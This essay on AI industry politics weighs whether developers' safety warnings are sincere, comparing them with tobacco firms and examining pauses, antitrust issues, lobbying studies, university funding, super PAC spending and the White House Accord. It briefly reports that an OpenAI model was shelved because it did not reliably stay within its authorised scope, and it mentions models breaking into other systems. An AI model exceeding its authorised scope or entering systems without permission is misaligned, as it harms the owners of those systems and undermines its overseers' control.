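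OpenAI mostly held back after something had gone wrong. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its model training. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Shelving a flagship product is expensive, so the decision is some evidence that the warnings are more than talk. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would make sacrifices for the public, because a model that breaks into other people's systems would also endanger the company. Cigarettes did not threaten their makers in this way, because the harm appeared decades after the sale.

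Anthropic's latest delay is a better test because, by its own account, no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. Pretraining would start in January instead of November, after improvements in security and in how reliably the model behaves as intended. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his argument that this was a very substantial delay when leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. UA.News reports that the company had also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and related work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, though smaller research projects continued.

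Anthropic also began waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable successors, though safety research is exempt. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay. If that count is right, Anthropic accepted a delay while a rival was releasing quickly.

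Tech Trenches makes the strongest case for discounting these sacrifices. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining begins, and the company decides what counts as safety research. It released two models on 9 November, shortly before its shares went on sale, so the delay did not affect the products it was selling that quarter. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day. The 26 October prospectus had already disclosed the delay as a risk to investors and attributed it to the need to protect the model from theft, which Anthropic would want to do even if it cared nothing about public safety.

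The prospectus also supports Amodei's account, because false statements in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. As Tech Trenches concedes, the company probably moved the date. The company told investors about the cost a month before Amodei told the public about the benefit. This is hard to reconcile with an invented pause, though a company can make a real sacrifice and still choose a good moment to publicise it.

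On this evidence, Anthropic's warnings are not empty, and OpenAI's probably are not either. Competition best explains Anthropic's conduct, provided that a company with a lead will give up a little of it for safety. Commercial pressure remains a plausible explanation, because the delays have been short and have mostly affected future models. The companies' conduct cannot show which explanation is right, because no government has yet offered them a binding rule on the speed of development to accept or resist.

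### Agreements to hide and agreements to slow down

Tobacco companies cooperated to keep information from the public, so a company that broke the agreement would have told smokers the truth. AI companies say they need to cooperate to slow down. A company that broke such an agreement would release stronger models sooner, which would be bad for the public only if the warnings are right. The tobacco companies also made their agreement in private, whereas Amodei published his proposal and asked the government to mediate the discussions or at least permit them.

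Competition law may make it risky for AI developers to agree to pause together, even for safety. When competitors agree to restrict output, American courts usually condemn the agreement without considering the reasons, and Felstead argues that a joint pause might count as such an agreement. Each company could decide on its own to pause without much legal risk. But a pause that other companies could rely on would need notification, verification and penalties, which would prove that an agreement existed. A safety motive might not be a valid defence. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence when engineers argued that they had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous work.

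On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent company, SpaceXAI, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs rely largely on Amodei's essay and the public replies of the other companies' leaders. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. The allegation is unproven, and leaders who publicly agree on a goal have not necessarily made a contract. Even so, the threat of years of litigation gives company lawyers a reason to advise against a firmer agreement.

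The tobacco history supports some of this suspicion. Companies that meet to agree on safety standards could also agree on what to call an incident or how long to keep one secret, and the public might not find out. Outside evaluators and published terms would make this harder. A law would remove the need for a private agreement, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Antitrust officials have mostly said that existing law already allows cooperation on safety, and the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any company with a concern. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no law to slow AI development, and each company was still setting its own pace.

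## How AI companies lobby and fund research

While the heads of AI companies were asking for rules, their companies, executives and investors were paying for lobbyists, election advertising and academic research. Tobacco companies had paid for all three, and several groups of researchers have compared the two industries. These researchers have documented many ways AI companies seek influence, but have much less evidence of how much influence the companies gain.

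### Studies of regulatory capture

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for signs that companies were bending regulation to their own benefit, and recorded 249 instances. They worked from a list of 27 mechanisms, drawn partly from research on the tobacco, oil and drug industries, that includes bribery, private meetings with officials and "hyping technologies". Two team members annotated each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion.

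Twenty-five of the articles came from a private forum where researchers shared news about regulation and capture, so they were bound to include mechanisms. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The two sets gave very different results.

| | 25 articles from the researchers' forum | 75 Reuters articles |
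|---|---|---|
| Instances found | 79 | 170 |
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that reported lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that reported a revolving door (people moving between government and industry) | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with no mechanism | 0 | 11 |

Only two of the 75 Reuters articles reported lobbying, although Birhane and colleagues describe the EU's technology laws as the biggest target of corporate lobbying. Companies lobby in private, so a count of news stories mostly picks up their public speeches. A similar sample from 1963 would have included the Tobacco Institute's press releases but not Addison Yeaman's cable about withholding the nicotine research.

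The most common category covered attempts to influence public discussion, such as playing down risks or complaining about unfair rules. A company that says a law will slow innovation may be wrong or self-interested, but officials can hear the argument and reject it. Another common category included reported breaches of copyright and privacy law. Breaking a law is different from capturing the people who write it, so 249 is not a count of captured rules. The annotators also disagreed often at first, recording exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none in common for 35.

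Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what it causes. They still urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency, which the count alone cannot justify. The individual cases are more useful because anyone can check them. For example, Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to the AI company Mistral and a shareholder in it. The articles contained ten revolving-door cases, and in four, officials still held a stake in a company while in office.

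Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 people who work on AI policy and may see things that journalists miss. Fifteen said companies influence policy through agenda-setting, steering officials towards some problems and away from others. Ten named academic capture, in which companies influence researchers and what they study. These are the opinions of a small group, and some may be based on the same news stories.

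American agencies generally have to invite written comments before they make a rule. Under the theory of information capture, companies gain control by submitting more technical material than anyone else can match or regulators can digest. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little support for this theory. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used software to extract every source they cited. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence than those from universities, governments and civil society groups, which cited more research and more law.

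The researchers used Claude to sort some of the sources, though its maker, Anthropic, has an interest in AI rules. They checked 623 of its classifications by hand and found three errors. A larger limitation is that they measured what commenters supplied, not what regulators did with it. The earlier studies of American rulemaking they review found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. Companies that can meet with regulators may not need to cite research to influence them.

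### Company money in universities

The tobacco industry's archives show why it chose to pay particular outside scientists. To find out how many computer scientists take money from large technology companies, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, searched the websites and CVs of 267 research professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI.

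The study found that 77 professors had received company money and 72 had not. It could not determine the funding of the other 118. Its headline figure of 52% is the share who had received company money among the 149 professors whose funding was known. If none of the other 118 had received any, the share among all 267 would be 29%, and if all of them had, it would be 73%.

Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 of the 33 with known funding (58%) had received company money. The share was the same among all professors working on AI. A broader count that included past jobs, internships and doctoral funding reached 32 of the 33. But it treats a summer internship the same as a research grant, so it is weak evidence of who depends on the companies.

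The study also covers only four elite universities and includes only ethics papers published up to April 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so it is best read as history. Companies also do research themselves. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most accepted papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025).

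Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether funded professors reached different conclusions. Bero and Barnes tested this in reviews of second-hand smoke and found a very strong association. Abdalla and Abdalla also do not claim that the companies intended to influence anyone. They point out that historians can show the tobacco industry's intentions only because lawsuits made its documents public, and no lawsuit has done the same for technology companies' research grants.

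Some individual cases still look similar to what tobacco and oil companies did. Leaked documents showed that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had paid for it. Google has also dismissed critical research on the grounds that the group behind it took money from Oracle, a rival.

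Researchers who refused every grant would still depend partly on AI companies, because they would need a company's permission to study its unreleased models or internal data.

### The dispute over evidence

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the most expensive AI models. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and report incidents, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The state could have sued developers who broke these rules. Newsom wrote that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had told him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

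Casper and colleagues argue that such demands repeat the tobacco and oil companies' case for delay. They print part of Lofgren's letter beside two older statements without saying who wrote which, and the three are hard to tell apart. In the older two, a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and the physicist Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action".

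These claims are worded similarly but are not equally bad. The doctor spoke a year after the Surgeon General's committee had found that smoking causes lung cancer, so he was asking for evidence that already existed. When Singer wrote, even the IPCC could not yet separate human warming from natural variation. Lofgren's statement about mass casualties was true in 2024, and as far as anyone knows, nobody in the industry was hiding proof that it was false.

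The stronger part of Casper and colleagues' argument distinguishes substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do, as a ban on an ingredient limits a food company. Process rules govern how a developer works and what it records, as a requirement for nutrition labels does for a food company. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

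Suppose, as an invented example, that officials think there is a 20% chance that a type of model is dangerous and would do $30 billion of harm a year. Banning it would cost $10 billion a year in lost benefits. The expected harm is 20% of $30 billion, or $6 billion a year, so a ban would cost more than it saved. Now suppose that a reporting rule costing $100 million would show within a year whether the model is dangerous, and that the companies would not publish the data without it. If the model proved dangerous, banning it would save a net $20 billion a year. The reporting rule is therefore worth 20% of $20 billion, or $4 billion, for every later year, which is many times its cost. If the possible harm were $60 billion a year, the expected harm would be $12 billion, and a ban would be worth imposing without waiting for the data.

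Much of the disagreement disappears once process rules are separated from substantive ones. Casper and colleagues mainly criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors. The paper asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policy, which is close to what Casper and colleagues call substantive regulation. It also called for incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues object that it gave regulators no particular role in either, and that others can easily use a vague call for research as an excuse. The 2025 California report, of which Bommasani was a lead author, also favoured compulsory disclosure and outside checks, so both groups now support process rules.

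Casper and colleagues also found that five of the seventeen authors had company ties that the 2024 article did not list. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four were co-founders of AI and data companies. The authors later added a general note that some had other affiliations, without naming them. Such omissions were common in research on second-hand smoke. They make an argument for patience harder to trust, but they don't make it less likely to be correct.

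Another objection is that acting quickly can help the companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that lawmakers who hurry to regulate a technology they don't understand will get their expertise from the companies that dominate it. Tobacco history supports this warning, since industry members of the National Cancer Institute's working group used their places to obstruct research. But waiting does not make officials better informed, because the companies still hold the records. The danger is greatest when a law adopts tests that developers wrote. Outside assessors and expert public staff would reduce it.

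A demand for more evidence is more reasonable when the person making it supports collecting that evidence. The TIRC called for more research but avoided the experiments that could have settled the question. An AI developer can consistently oppose a ban for lack of evidence if it accepts compulsory reporting and outside tests. If it also opposes the reporting, it is helping to prevent the collection of the evidence it asks for, whatever its motive. By this test, Newsom had a fair case against SB 1047's limits on release but a much weaker one against its safety plans, audits and incident reports.

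Casper and colleagues listed 15 process rules that governments could adopt, including registration of models, third-party risk assessments, and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the United States had fully met only one, by having a government institute to study AI safety. They may underrate what the other rules would cost small companies, though they reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised the most burdensome measures.

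### State laws and federal pre-emption

AI developers disagreed about California's SB 1047. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, that rules for advanced models should come from the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk said that California should probably pass it.

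A year later Newsom signed a milder law that relied mainly on transparency. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI had asked him to treat companies as complying if they signed up to the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

By 2026 the argument had moved to pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* describes it as a key dispute between the political groups spending money on AI. Developers reasonably object to following fifty sets of rules, but a federal law can also block stronger state rules, as the 1965 cigarette labelling law did.

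A company that says it supports federal regulation could therefore mean a law that sets a minimum states can exceed or one that sets a maximum they can't. OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules in September 2026 did not by itself make clear which kind of law the company would accept, or whether it would back a particular bill.

### Spending on the 2026 elections

Most of the AI industry's political money in 2026 went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from OpenAI investors. A rival network, Public First, started a few months later. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the method to the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which raised a huge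 fund, attacked candidates who wanted stricter rules and supported friendly ones in both parties.

The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
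| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Bores, a New York State Assembly member who wrote the state's AI safety law, lost the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in June. His race was the clearest case of the Fairshake method, because the network spent heavily against a legislator who had regulated the industry. According to federal election records, the two networks spent $21.3 million on this race, slightly below the groups' combined figure, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries.

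The success rates in the table are misleading because many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats. A few days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. He attributes this caution to public anger about data centres and jobs. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the committees' largest general election spending was on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her, and she lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

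Political spending did not reliably win agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's funders opposed. NBC's exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. Bores said the spending against him had served to "elevate the issue of AI".

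Some of the money was hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites a report by The Intercept, which published Sledge's analysis, that Leading the Future had passed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A campaign finance watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, but the allegation is unproven. The network did not answer The Intercept's request for comment.

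Cigarette makers held the same position for decades, whereas AI money paid for both sides of this fight. But both networks have technology donors who want AI to succeed, and neither campaigned to stop its development.

### What each developer says and backs

The gap between words and money is widest at OpenAI. The company asked for mandatory national rules in September, but its president, Greg Brockman, had helped to fund Leading the Future, the network that campaigned for light rules and helped to defeat Bores. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million in the 2026 elections, mostly to Republican campaigns. He gave Leading the Future $25 million early in the year and dropped a plan to give the same again after many OpenAI employees objected. The money was his own, so it doesn't prove what the company's policy is, but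 he also represents OpenAI in public and joined Sam Altman in proposing limits on AI in November. The employees' success is evidence that staff can restrain a company's leaders. The archives show nothing comparable at Reynolds or Philip Morris in the 1950s.

Anthropic's spending fits its statements better. The company gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of it be spent on elections, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million himself. Public First later sent $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who won a seat in Congress. The condition on Anthropic's gift limits less than it seems to, since money for one activity frees other money for another. Anthropic has also mostly backed rules that require things it already does, such as publishing a safety policy, so they demand little change from it and might demand more from a careless rival.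 Amodei's November proposal to let the government block a release would be a harder test, because it could stop Anthropic's own models.

Google has said less about legislation, though it opposed SB 1047. NDTV Profit names nobody from the company among the donors to the two networks. Google's influence is easier to see in research, where it gives grants, sponsors conferences and publishes its own papers. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a conference that Google sponsored to shift the debate about competition law, with a single critic invited for balance.

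Meta's leaders warn of catastrophe less than OpenAI's and Anthropic's do, so they are less open to the charge of saying one thing and backing another. Meta opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 it set up its own political committees for state elections. Birhane and colleagues report that it spent millions on advertisements presenting data centres as good for farming towns in Iowa and New Mexico. This is ordinary corporate advocacy, like the tobacco industry's 1964 brochure about federal revenue.

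xAI's record is mostly that of its founder. Musk was unusual among the heads of AI companies in supporting SB 1047. He put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, far more than both AI networks together, including about $224 million for Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly all the statewide races. Little of this can be read as a view on AI regulation, because he has many other political interests.

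### The White House accord

The federal government has so far asked developers for voluntary commitments. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). The framework for these reviews was not public, and on 9 September a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Confidential reviews may protect security secrets, but they also prevent outsiders from knowing whether the government found a problem or what the company did about it.

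On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Brockman, Musk and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Under the one-page accord, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes at length, each company agrees to four things:

1. It will monitor its models during training and use, and have controls to stop them from entering other computer systems.
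2. An internal team will check that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them too.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign his "super intelligence" accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

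All four commitments are about process, and Casper and colleagues think governments should require steps of that kind straight away. The weakness is that the auditors report to a company's own directors, and the terms that IANS quotes do not require anyone to send the reports to a regulator or the public. An accord like this would not have exposed Wakeham's memo on carcinogens, which circulated only among Philip Morris's managers.

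British cigarette makers used voluntary agreements to head off binding rules, and the accord could serve the same purpose, although it includes a statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. If a signer later fights a bill containing the same four steps, it will be hard to believe the company wanted more than publicity. In November, Amodei went further than the accord by calling for compulsory audits. The other signers had not faced a bill containing the four steps.

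The elections of 3 November made it more likely that internal documents will come out. Democrats won a majority in the House of Representatives, whose new members include Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, promised technology executives a flood of subpoenas, which could bring out such documents without a lawsuit. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, answered that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The president could also veto a bill. A developer that wants no law needs to block a bill at only one stage, as the opponents of the Waxman–Markey climate bill did.
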